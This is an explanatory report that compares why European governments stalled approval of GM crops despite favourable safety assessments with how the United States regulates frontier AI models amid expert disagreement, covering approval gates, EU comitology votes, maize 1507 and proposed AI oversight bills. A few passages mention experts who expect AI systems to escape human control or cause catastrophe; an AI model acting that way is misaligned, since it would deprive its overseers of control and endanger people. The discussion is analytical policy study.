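# Expert agreement and expert disagreement in the politics of approving new technologies

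## What is being compared, and what counts as a political veto?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, for instance to make maize resist an insect or survive a weedkiller. European governments have blocked or delayed them for decades, although scientific assessments of their food safety were mostly favourable.

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. Qualified researchers openly disagree about whether such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, large-scale destruction or a permanent loss of human control. Yet developers in the United States need no formal permit to release a new model, and the first government blocks came only in 2026.

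In these two cases, politicians seem to have stopped the technology that scientists agreed about and let through the one they disagreed about, which is the reverse of what one might expect. But the cases also differ in their legal starting point, which does not depend on what scientists think, and that difference has to be clear before anyone draws a lesson from the pair.

### The approval gate

An approval gate is a rule that nobody may sell or release a product until a public body has permitted it. Medicines are a familiar example, but most food has no such gate. Article 14 of the European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), forbids the sale of unsafe food, but a baker does not need a permit to sell a new kind of bread. If officials have reason to suspect that a food already on sale is unsafe, they may restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, even when it complies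 with every specific rule for that food.

Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003), nobody may market GM food without an authorisation. The applicant must demonstrate that the food has no adverse effects on human health, animal health or the environment, does not mislead consumers, and does not leave them worse nourished than the food it replaces. This puts the burden of proof on the company. Officials can wait for it to make its case, whereas they need grounds for suspicion to stop the sale of an ordinary loaf.

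The United States has no formal approval requirement for frontier AI models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A commentary in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it.

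Some critics think the gate exists in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's framework, which officials had still not published in mid-October, a "de facto" licensing system. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cited a White House official's statement that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". A developer who believes that threat will behave much as if it needed a permit. The legal position still differs from a gate in one important respect, because the developer can release its model if officials stay silent.

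### Who estimates the danger, and who decides

European food law divides the work between scientists and politicians. Risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger, has four steps under the general food law. For a GM maize that produces a new protein, assessors first ask whether the protein could harm anyone, for example as an allergen (hazard identification). They then work out how severe the harm would be and at what dose (hazard characterisation), and how much of the protein people are likely to eat (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine these answers into an overall estimate of the risk (risk characterisation). The law treats risk as a function of how probable and how severe a harm is. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is responsible for this work for GM products.

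Risk management is the political decision about what to do about a danger. Officials weigh the available policies, consult interested parties, and consider the risk assessment together with "other legitimate factors". These factors can be societal, economic, traditional, ethical or environmental, and officials may also consider whether a control is feasible.

Officials may therefore lawfully depart from their scientists' advice. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months of a valid application, and the European Commission then has three months to submit a draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives. Under Article 7 of the GM food regulation, the Commission must take account of EFSA's opinion, the relevant law and those other legitimate factors. It must also explain any difference between its draft and the opinion, which implies that the law allows them to differ.

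The reason given in the preamble is that a scientific assessment cannot always supply all the information a decision needs. EFSA can estimate how likely a crop is to cross with a wild relative, but it has no special competence to judge how much a country should mind if that happens, or how to weigh cheaper animal feed against the wishes of farmers who want to keep their fields free of GM plants. Voters can remove a minister who gets such a trade-off wrong, but they have no comparable power over a toxicologist. The weakness of the arrangement is that a minister who merely fears an unpopular decision can call that fear a societal factor.

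The precautionary principle gives officials another lawful ground. Under Article 7 of the general food law, they may take provisional measures when an assessment has identified a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate, restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and be reviewed within a reasonable time. Because this ground requires scientific uncertainty, it applies more easily when experts disagree than when they all find a product safe.

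### Veto, override, division and default

A political veto is a block or lasting delay of a product by elected or appointed officials that the expert safety assessment did not call for. For example, if the safety authority clears a maize and a farm minister refuses it because voters dislike it, that is a political veto. Refusing a maize after scientists find a dangerous allergen in it is not, because the minister is following their advice. The term implies no criticism, since refusing a safe product for an excellent ethical reason is still a political veto. Delay is harder to classify than refusal. Statutory time limits are a rough guide, but EFSA gets more time whenever it asks the applicant for more information, and a wait for missing data is not a veto.

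A government overrides an expert consensus when it decides against what nearly all relevant experts have concluded, for example by banning a vaccine that practically every qualified immunologist considers safe. It can also override a consensus without vetoing anything, for example by keeping a pesticide on sale to protect the harvest when toxicologists agree that it is poisoning farm workers. The Commission would have to give reasons for authorising a GM food against EFSA's advice, as well as for refusing one that EFSA had cleared. But because the applicant must demonstrate safety, other legitimate factors can support refusing a safe product far more easily than authorising one that has failed its safety assessment.

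Experts are divided when qualified people with the same evidence reach different conclusions about a risk. For example, two AI researchers are divided if they read the same test results and one expects later models to escape human control while the other finds the idea far-fetched. The term excludes disputes about values, in which people agree on the size of a risk but disagree on whether it is worth taking. It also excludes manufactured disagreement, an appearance of division that interested parties have created or inflated, as when a company pays for doubts that few independent scientists share.

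A political veto is harder to identify when experts disagree. If nearly all experts find a product safe, a government that blocks it plainly goes beyond their advice. But if experts are split, a government that bans the product agrees with some of them and can always say it followed the science. If researchers accepted that claim every time, they could never count a decision as a veto when experts disagree. A workable rule is to compare the decision with the collective opinion of the body responsible for the assessment, where one exists. Catastrophic AI risk has no settled equivalent of an EFSA opinion, so anyone who calls a block on an AI model a veto has to name the assessment it departed from.

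The default outcome is what happens to the product if the deciding body reaches no decision. *If American officials form no view on a new AI model, its developer may release it.*

### What an undecided government leaves in place

A product that needs approval is usually kept off the market until it gets it, but legislators can choose a different default. The GM food regulation keeps a new GM food off the market until it is authorised. But if an existing authorisation reaches the end of its ten-year term before officials decide on renewal, the food stays on the market, provided the delay is not the authorisation holder's fault.

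A hung vote can still lead to a decision. When the member states' representatives do not reach a large enough majority for or against a GM product, the matter returns to the Commission. The political scientists Mühlböck and Tosun reported in 2017 that the Commission had always authorised the product in that situation.

The American AI Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in November 2026. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

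The table below sets out the ordinary defaults. "Agreed" here means agreed that the product is safe.

| | Approval required before sale or release | Release permitted unless banned |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agreed** | *Example: a new GM food that EFSA has cleared.* Indecision keeps it off the market, contrary to the experts' finding. | *Example: an ordinary loaf of bread.* Indecision leaves it on sale, in line with the experts' finding. |
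| **Experts divided** | *Example: a new medicine on which the regulator's advisers have split.* Indecision keeps it off the market, the result that the more worried experts would prefer. | *Example: a frontier AI model in the United States.* Indecision leaves it available, the result that the less worried experts would prefer. |

In the top left cell, a product can fail without any official having to argue that it is dangerous. In the bottom row, the default rule determines which camp of experts gets its way, whatever the merits of its evidence. If experts agree that a product is dangerous and the government makes no decision, the product stays off the market where approval is required before sale, as the experts advise, but otherwise it can be sold against their advice.

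Where there is no gate, officials need a specific power to stop a product, and the terms of that power matter as much as its existence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, a power that applies to systems already in use. The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

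Under a test like Anthropic's, expert disagreement would probably help the developer, because the government would struggle to prove an imminent risk that many specialists deny. Under the GM food regulation, disagreement would probably hurt the applicant, because the applicant has to show that the food is safe and officials can point to the dissenters.

### How likely a veto is, and how legitimate

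People who discuss these cases often treat two questions as one. The first is the causal question of whether disagreement among experts makes officials more likely to veto a product. The second is whether a veto is more justified when experts disagree than when they agree and officials override them.

It is easy to confuse explaining a ban with justifying it, because "the scientists disagree" can be offered as either. A minister who had always wanted to ban a product might wait for his advisers to disagree so that he had cover. Their disagreement would help explain the ban but do little to justify it. A ban can also be well justified and never happen, because no official has the power to impose it.

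Comparing GM food with frontier AI is a poor way to test whether expert agreement affects how often governments veto a technology, because the two cases also differ in law. Experts agree about GM food, which needs formal approval, and disagree about frontier AI, which doesn't need it. If governments veto GM products more often, the approval requirement could explain the whole difference. A fairer test would compare products that go before the same approval body under the same law, some with advisers who agree and some with advisers who are divided.

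When every product needs official approval, one can calculate the share that officials refuse. Without that requirement, the only products on record are those that somebody tried to stop. Officials can still block a product in such a system. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, recounts that export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026, and that the company restored it on July 1. But one cannot calculate a rate from a single block without knowing how many other models officials seriously considered stopping.

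A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the perceived, or descriptive, sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its people believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Normative legitimacy depends on whether power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe.

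A survey can therefore show that a veto is popular without showing that it is justified. If most of a country welcomes a ban on a harmless food because of a false rumour, the ban has plenty of perceived legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham objected to equating legitimacy with perceived legitimacy. He argued that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", including their standards for what makes power rightful. If the same public thinks the state should ban food only on evidence of harm, the ban fails by the public's own standard. Beetham's test gives surveys a larger role than a purely philosophical standard would, because somebody has to find out what people's standards are.

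Philosophers also disagree about whether legitimacy comes from the procedure behind a decision or from the quality of the result. Mühlböck and Tosun's complaint about GM food concerns procedure. They argued that the Commission's authorisations lack democratic legitimacy because they depend on too few member states opposing them, when they should depend on enough supporting them. The approvals they criticise had favourable scientific advice behind them, but evidence that the products are safe would not answer the complaint. A defender could reply that the Commission followed the law and reached a sound result, but would still have to explain why that is enough to make the authorisations legitimate.

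A government can also act legitimately without being right. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and something similar seems true of single decisions. A parliament may have the right to refuse a safe crop and still be making a mistake.

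## How did European approval of GM crops stall when the safety assessments were favourable?

The European Union decides on GM crops through comitology, a procedure in which committees of member-state representatives vote on the European Commission's draft decisions. These committees have almost never managed to approve or reject a GM crop. The Commission then usually authorised imports, mostly for animal feed, on its own. But long delays and national bans kept European farmers from planting almost any GM variety.

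### One application, step by step

A company that wants to import a new GM soybean files an application with a national authority, which sends it to EFSA for a safety assessment. (For a crop that farmers would grow in Europe, the assessment also covers the environment.) If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission puts a draft authorisation to a standing committee on which every member state has a seat.

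The committee needs a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft. Since November 2014 this has meant at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore makes it harder for either side to win. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the official result is "no opinion".

The Commission can then amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where governments send more senior representatives and vote under the same rule. Ministers in the Council, which represents the member governments, used to take this second vote. A qualified majority against the soybean would block its approval. After another "no opinion", the decision returns to the Commission.

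Under the old rules the Commission then had to adopt its own draft. A 2011 regulation says only that it "may" do so, which seems to leave it free to refuse. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) argues that this freedom is narrow for GM products. Because these products need authorisation, the applicant has a right to a decision within a reasonable time, and the Commission cannot simply shelve the file. The paper adds that the Commission had never been able to use "other legitimate factors" to justify an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considered safe.

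This kind of deadlock is normal for GM authorisations but rare elsewhere in EU policy. Standing committees in all fields held about 5,800 votes from 2012 to 2014, and about 3% ended in "no opinion".

### From the moratorium to the present rules

European governments once reached a qualified majority in favour of a GM crop. In 1998, ten of the fifteen member states voted for MON810, an insect-resistant maize, while one voted against and four abstained.

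New approvals then stopped. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) dates the "de facto" moratorium from 1998 to 2004. No EU law banned new GM crops in those years, but national governments held few votes on them while lawmakers rewrote the rules. Lawmakers passed a directive on releasing GM organisms into the environment in 2001 and a regulation on GM food and feed in 2003.

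Governments still disagreed after the moratorium ended, and the Commission began authorising products again without their support. A 2015 directive and a 2026 regulation later changed the rules more than the votes on individual crops did. The directive allows national bans on cultivation, and the regulation takes many gene-edited plants out of the GM procedure.

### Countries mattered more than crops

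To find out what decided the votes, Smart and colleagues collected the results of 61 ballots in the standing committee and 57 at the appeal stage, held between December 2003 and early 2015. The ballots covered 50 GM crops, all of which had a favourable opinion from EFSA. The governments reached a qualified majority only once, in the standing committee. (The Commission's review counts none at all under the 2003 regulation.)

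The researchers reasoned that votes would vary with the crop if governments judged each one on its merits, but would depend mainly on the country voting if the system was in gridlock. They tested this with a series of logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a yes vote. The first included only the voting country, and later ones added the year, the type of plant, its engineered trait, its intended use and the home region of the company behind it.

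Adding these factors improved the model's fit only slightly. Pseudo-R² measures how well such a model fits, with 0 meaning that it does no better than assuming the same odds for every vote. For the appeal stage, country alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.44, and the full set of factors raised it only to 0.47. A government that opposed an insect-resistant maize would probably also oppose a herbicide-tolerant soybean. There were a few exceptions. Oilseed rape won less support than other crops, and a carnation with altered petals won more. Crops for cultivation also won less support in the standing committee, although there were very few of them.

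At the appeal stage, Austria and Croatia opposed every authorisation and the Netherlands supported every one. Support grew slightly over the period, with the odds of a yes vote at that stage rising by roughly 14% a year. Smart and colleagues said the gridlock was weakening but did not expect a qualified majority in the foreseeable future.

In October 2014, European governments voted on Monsanto's application for a GM oilseed rape. Under the weighted voting then in force, approval needed 260 of 352 votes, and the application received 140. Even if France, Germany, Italy and Poland had all changed sides, it would have fallen six votes short. But the governments that withheld their support held just over 210 votes, so they could not have rejected the crop even if they had all voted against it.

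In these votes, a favourable opinion from the responsible scientific body was not enough to win governments over. EFSA had cleared every crop in the sample, so the votes cannot be used to test whether governments treat a product more harshly when experts disagree.

### What moved a government's vote

Austria always votes against authorising GM products. To find out why ministers vote as they do, Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, examined all the authorisation requests on which ministers voted between 2004 and 2014. Ministers from countries where the public was more worried were less likely to vote yes. Ministers from green parties were also more likely to oppose a GM product, while those from agrarian parties voted according to the structure of their country's farm sector.

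Some countries also changed their votes over time. Mühlböck and Tosun suggest that France's shifts could be explained by gradual changes in public opinion, and Ireland's by changes of government. These shifts support their argument, because a fixed national trait such as climate or farming tradition could not easily explain them.

Ministers seem to behave this way on other issues too. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, found that governments respond to domestic opinion when they vote on EU legislation, and they attribute this to electoral incentives. The direction of influence is less certain for GM crops, because a minister who votes no in response to public worry may have helped cause that worry by warning about GM food for years.

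Voters gave ministers little reason to approve GM crops. The European Commission cites a 2010 Eurobarometer survey in which EU citizens saw no benefit in GM food and thought it probably unsafe. A minister who voted for a new GM maize therefore risked annoying voters over a product few of them wanted.

The Commission said the deadlock arose because governments' objections were mostly based on national concerns beyond health and the environment rather than on science. If so, another favourable safety opinion would not have changed many votes.

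Paskalev (2015), in *Commission’s GM Review and Reform Proposal*, blames the design of the procedure for excluding such concerns. A government might worry about a GM crop's effect on its small farms, or about the cost of keeping GM and ordinary harvests apart. These concerns count as "other legitimate factors", but in practice the Commission relied on EFSA's opinion alone. Paskalev argues that the Commission's drafts would have persuaded more governments if it had also weighed these factors. That may be true of governments whose votes varied, but it is hard to believe of Austria, which opposed every crop.

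He also thinks the Commission misread its legal position. It believed that it could not depart from EFSA's advice, and in this field it never had. But the EU courts give the institutions broad discretion over food safety, and in his view nothing in the cases the Commission cited would have made a reasoned refusal illegal. If he is right, the Commission could have openly refused a GM crop and given its reasons, instead of either authorising it or leaving the application undecided.

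Governments had their own reasons to leave the decision to Brussels. Large states such as Germany often abstained, which Mühlböck and Tosun call a softer form of approval because it prevents the majority that would stop the product. An abstaining minister can tell voters that the government never backed the crop. In February 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions when calculating the majority, which would have made this harder. In *Thirty six objections and counting*, the Green group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA) accused the member states of blocking the reform.

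### Imports got through, but few crops reached the fields

According to Smart and colleagues, by about 2015 the EU had authorised 61 GM crops for import and processing and one for cultivation. The United States had approved 115 for cultivation.

Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported feed. More than 60% of the EU's plant protein came from abroad in 2013, mainly as soybeans and soya meal, and 90% of these imports came from countries where about 90% of soybean fields were planted with GM varieties. Feed without GM material cost about €40 more per tonne under long-term contracts and up to €100 more on the spot market. Governments still failed to produce a majority for GM feed, but the Commission authorised it afterwards. The delay sometimes disrupted trade when exporting countries had already approved a crop that the EU had not.

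Few supermarkets stock food labelled as GM, even when it is authorised, but this is a commercial decision about what customers will buy rather than a political veto.

MON810, the maize from the 1998 vote, was the only GM crop that European farmers could plant in 2015. It covered 1.5% of the EU's maize area in 2013, and more than 90% of that was in Spain. Nine member states had banned it under safeguard clauses, which allow emergency restrictions on safety grounds. The Commission had also authorised Amflora, a GM potato, but the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2013.

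Companies had largely stopped applying to grow GM crops in Europe, so a count of refused applications would miss much of the block on approvals.

### The long wait of maize 1507

The American seed company Pioneer did apply, and its case became the longest-running of all. Alan Matthews tells the story in CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017). In 2001 Pioneer sought permission to cultivate maize 1507, which tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate and produces a protein that protects it against the corn borer, an insect whose larvae eat through the plant. In 2005 EFSA's experts concluded that the maize would not harm health or the environment in its proposed use.

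The standing committee deadlocked in 2009. Pioneer went to court over the delays, and in 2013 the General Court found that the Commission had failed to act. According to Matthews, this was the second case the company had won.

The Commission then submitted the maize to the governments for approval in February 2014. Nineteen of the 28 opposed it, but their combined voting weight, just under 60%, was too small to reject it. The table combines the Commission's counts up to 2014 with Matthews's for 2017.

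| Vote on cultivation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Qualified majority in favour |
| Amflora potato, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507, 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507, January 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 | No opinion |

The 2014 figures are voting intentions, because the ministers held no formal vote. This may be why Matthews counts the Netherlands among the opponents, although Smart and colleagues found that it had supported every authorisation at that stage.

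Researchers then published new papers on possible environmental harm from insect-resistant maize. The Commission asked EFSA to examine them, and in 2016 EFSA replied that it saw no need to revise its conclusions. The European Parliament had meanwhile urged the Commission, by large majorities, not to authorise the maize. The standing committee deadlocked again in January 2017, more than fifteen years after the application was submitted.

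Some of that time went to ordinary scientific work, and EFSA's recommendations on the maize had become more nuanced over the years, although its main conclusion did not change. But the delay that the court condemned in 2013 cannot be due to papers published after the 2014 vote. Paskalev describes the Commission's practice of returning GM files to EFSA without a decision as common and unlawful. At least part of the wait therefore fits the definition of a political veto, even though no official refused the maize.

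The case also qualifies Mühlböck and Tosun's statement that the Commission always authorised a product after a hung vote. The statement is true of the files on which the Commission took a final decision, but it could take many years to decide.

### National bans as a way out

Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission President in 2014, disliked authorising GM products against the wishes of most governments. He wanted the Commission to be able to give the majority view of elected governments "at least the same weight as scientific advice".

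Directive (EU) 2015/412, which the Commission first proposed in 2010, dealt with part of his complaint. It lets a member state restrict or ban the cultivation of an authorised GM crop on all or part of its territory. The state must give compelling reasons other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses, such as its farming policy or land-use plans. Previously, a government needed scientific evidence of a serious risk to impose an emergency ban on an authorised crop. Under the directive, it can ban cultivation of a crop even if it accepts that the crop is safe.

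Nineteen member states had used the directive by January 2017 to exclude all or part of their territory from MON810, maize 1507 and a third maize called Bt11. The Commission hoped that governments which could keep a crop out of their own fields would stop blocking it elsewhere. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania did move from opposing maize 1507 in 2014 to supporting it in 2017, and Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved from opposition to abstention. Sweden went the other way. But thirteen governments still voted against, and support remained far below a qualified majority. Smart and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a majority would require the large states to vote for cultivation, the use they found hardest to accept.

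In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed. Members of the European Parliament objected that Europe relied heavily on imported GM protein and that the plan could seriously endanger livestock production, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. Their objection suggests why politicians treated growing GM crops differently from importing them. Few European farmers would lose existing business under a ban on growing GM maize, but many would suffer without imported GM soya.

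### Gene-edited plants

In 2026 EU governments finally reached a qualified majority to loosen the rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques, which make targeted changes to a plant's DNA. The best known of these techniques is CRISPR, which scientists first described in 2012. Many older GM crops contain genes from another species, but a gene-edited plant may contain only a small change that could also have arisen naturally.

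Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, growers and sellers can generally treat it as conventional, although its seed bags must carry a label. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states may ban their cultivation, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains.

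Ministers approved the text on April 21, 2026. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), from a French watchdog critical of GM crops, reports that 18 of the 27 governments voted in favour, representing 66.59% of the population. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. The share in favour was just above the required 65%, so the vote would have failed without France, which had dropped its long-standing opposition in December 2025.

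The European Parliament accepted the ministers' text without amendment on June 17, 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). The regulation entered into force on July 16, but Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that most of its provisions will apply only from July 17, 2028. The simpler route to market is therefore not yet open in late 2026.

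Science was part of the case for the reform. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the new techniques as faster and more precise than older genetic engineering, and the law rests on the idea that a category 1 plant is equivalent to a conventional one. But this argument concerns a new group of plants, and crops with genes from other species remain under the old procedure, however many favourable opinions EFSA has given them. If better safety advice had been the main cause of the change, those crops would probably have benefited too.

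The economic argument had also become more prominent. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) lists food security, less dependence on other countries and fair competition for European producers among the rules' aims. Much of the dispute was about patents, which small breeders and farmers' unions feared would give large companies more control over seed.

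Slovenia's agriculture ministry objected to the loss of product labels, arguing that consumers had a right to know what they were buying, according to the news report *Rastlin z manj kot 20 spremembami genoma ne bo več treba označevati*. The European Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could not enter category 1, even if their genetic changes were small. That exclusion depends on what the plant does in the field and has little to do with how closely its DNA resembles a conventional plant's.

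The voting procedure probably contributed to the deadlock as well. When governments negotiate a law, they can trade concessions until enough of them agree, and no law passes if they fail. A vote on a single GM maize leaves them much less to bargain over, and if they fail to agree they can leave the decision to the Commission.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Public opinion is the best-supported explanation for the stall. It predicts how ministers voted on GM products, and broader research on Council votes makes it plausible that voters influenced ministers. But the evidence is correlational, and it explains why ministers opposed GM crops better than why the public did.

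One common explanation is BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that the disease had probably passed from cattle to people, after years of official reassurance that beef was safe. This could have made Europeans distrust later reassurances about food, but the timing fits the moratorium only loosely, since ten governments voted for MON810 two years after the announcement and only one voted against. The voting studies begin in 2003 or later and do not isolate the effect of BSE, so its influence remains plausible but untested.

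There is firmer evidence that farming interests influenced the outcome. According to Smart and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of their study, Mühlböck and Tosun found that votes varied with agriculture's share of employment and the extent of organic farming, and took this as a sign of lobbying against GM crops. Livestock farmers' need for cheap protein pushed in the opposite direction, and helps to explain why Parliament resisted national bans on GM feed.

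The voting rules explain why decisions deadlocked, but not why governments opposed approval. In votes on GM food and feed, more governments typically supported the Commission's draft than opposed it, so many imports would have passed under a simple majority. A simple majority would have rejected maize 1507 in 2014, when nineteen governments voted against it and five voted in favour.

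## How much do experts agree about GM food safety, and about catastrophic AI risk?

Scientists overwhelmingly agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as conventional foods. AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, with published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity ranging from zero to almost 100%.

Scientists agree more about whether people can safely eat GM crops than about what the crops do to farms and wildlife. AI researchers differ in their estimates of extinction risk, but they agree more about what AI systems can already do and about the need for safety research.

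Some of the extra disagreement about AI probably arises because the question is harder to test, rather than because of the experts themselves. Toxicologists can feed an approved maize to rats and look for harm, but nobody can run an equivalent trial on an AI system that does not exist yet.

### How far the agreement on GM food goes

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 2014 it asked members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society, whether GM foods were generally safe to eat, and 88% said yes, compared with 37% of American adults. This was the widest gap between scientists and the public on any issue Pew compared.

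AAAS members include physicists and geologists, who may know little about food toxicology. Their answers show that scientists in general trust the specialists, which is good evidence of agreement but weaker evidence of safety. Pew also asked only whether GM food is safe to eat, so a botanist who worried about herbicide-resistant weeds could honestly have answered yes.

A 20-member committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications for the 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops*. The committee compared the chemical make-up of GM and conventional crops, reviewed animal feeding trials, and looked at disease rates in whole populations.

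The committee compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. If GM food caused a lot of cancer or kidney disease, the rates should have diverged after it was introduced. The committee found no such pattern. The comparison is crude, because diets and health care differ between continents in many other ways, and it could easily miss a small effect. But the other evidence supported the same conclusion, and the committee found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe than conventional ones.

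The committee was more guarded about the environment. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but said that long-term ecological changes were hard to assess. It found that insect-resistant crops had reduced both losses and insecticide use, but that weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller that many GM crops tolerate, and that this had become a major problem for farmers. It saw little sign that genetic engineering had made American yields grow faster. Economic results varied with the crop, local pests and the farmer's access to credit.

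A scientist could therefore accept that a GM maize is safe to eat and still think a country had good reasons not to grow it. European governments went against very strong scientific agreement when they withheld support for importing GM soybeans as feed. Their opposition to cultivation went against EFSA's opinions, but those opinions had weaker support among scientists in general.

EFSA gave a favourable opinion on all 50 crops in Smart and colleagues' study of EU votes. These opinions are weaker evidence than 50 independent findings would be, because EFSA's experts apply the same guidelines each time and rely heavily on studies that applicants supply. A company is also unlikely to submit a crop that it expects to fail. Dissent within EFSA was rare, but in 2009 two members of its biological hazards panel formally dissented from a joint opinion on antibiotic-resistance genes in GM plants. Amflora,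 the potato whose authorisation the General Court later annulled, contained such a gene.

### The scientists who dispute the consensus

Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015), in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, rejected the idea that scientists agree and called the supposed consensus "an artificial construct". More than 300 scientists and legal experts had signed their statement, according to ENSSER's *"No scientific consensus on GMO safety" statement published in peer-reviewed journal* (2015). ENSSER is a European network of scientists critical of GM crops, and Hilbeck chaired it at the time.

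The three hundred signatures on ENSSER's *Statement* show that dissenters exist, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign. The *Statement* describes the signatories as experts in the scientific, legal, social and safety-assessment aspects of GM organisms. A lawyer may have a well-founded view of how regulators handle evidence without being able to judge a feeding trial. Someone could also sign a statement that the debate is not over without believing that GM food is harmful.

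*We Declare No Consensus!* (2015), a blog post written in reply, cites the National Academies, the American Medical Association and dozens of other bodies that had affirmed the safety of GM crops. It also objects that Hilbeck's co-authors were all public opponents of the technology. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not refute them.

Bioscience Resource Project's *No scientific consensus on GMO safety affirm 300 scientists* reports the dissenters' most serious charge, that GM safety studies lacked independent funding and that companies refused research material to scientists who would not sign contracts restricting publication. If companies could suppress inconvenient studies, the published literature would make GM crops look safer than they are.

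But some of the evidence does not depend on company money. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members of the National Academies committee had financial conflicts of interest that its report did not disclose. This weakens the report's authority somewhat, but bodies with different funders in many countries reached much the same conclusion about food safety.

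The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published the most famous study claiming harm in 2012. They kept 200 rats for two years and reported more tumours and earlier deaths among those that ate a GM maize or drank water containing Roundup, the weedkiller the maize tolerates. But each group had only ten males or ten females, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age, so chance could easily have produced such differences. EFSA judged the design inadequate. The original journal retracted the paper in 2013, calling the results inconclusive though not fraudulent, and *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished it the following year.

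Loening (2015), in *A challenge to scientific integrity*, defended Séralini's team and accused their critics of relying on entrenched assumptions and misrepresenting published work. Some of the attacks on the study were certainly fierce, but even if they were unfair, its small sample of ten rats per group is still a weakness.

National authorities also objected to particular crops, sometimes in ways that exaggerated how much scientists disagreed. In January 2008 the politician who chaired a French advisory committee announced that it had "serious doubts" about MON810, the insect-resistant maize, citing the spread of its pollen and possible harm to other species. Most of the scientists on the committee protested that they had written no such thing in their report. France banned cultivation anyway, and EFSA later found no new evidence to support the ban.

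Scientists did disagree about GM crops, but only a small minority doubted that approved products were safe to eat, and their best-known experiment was weak.

### What AI researchers say about catastrophe

AI researchers often call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects several from well-known figures. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put his at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano each gave about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have warned about AI for years, were close to 100%.

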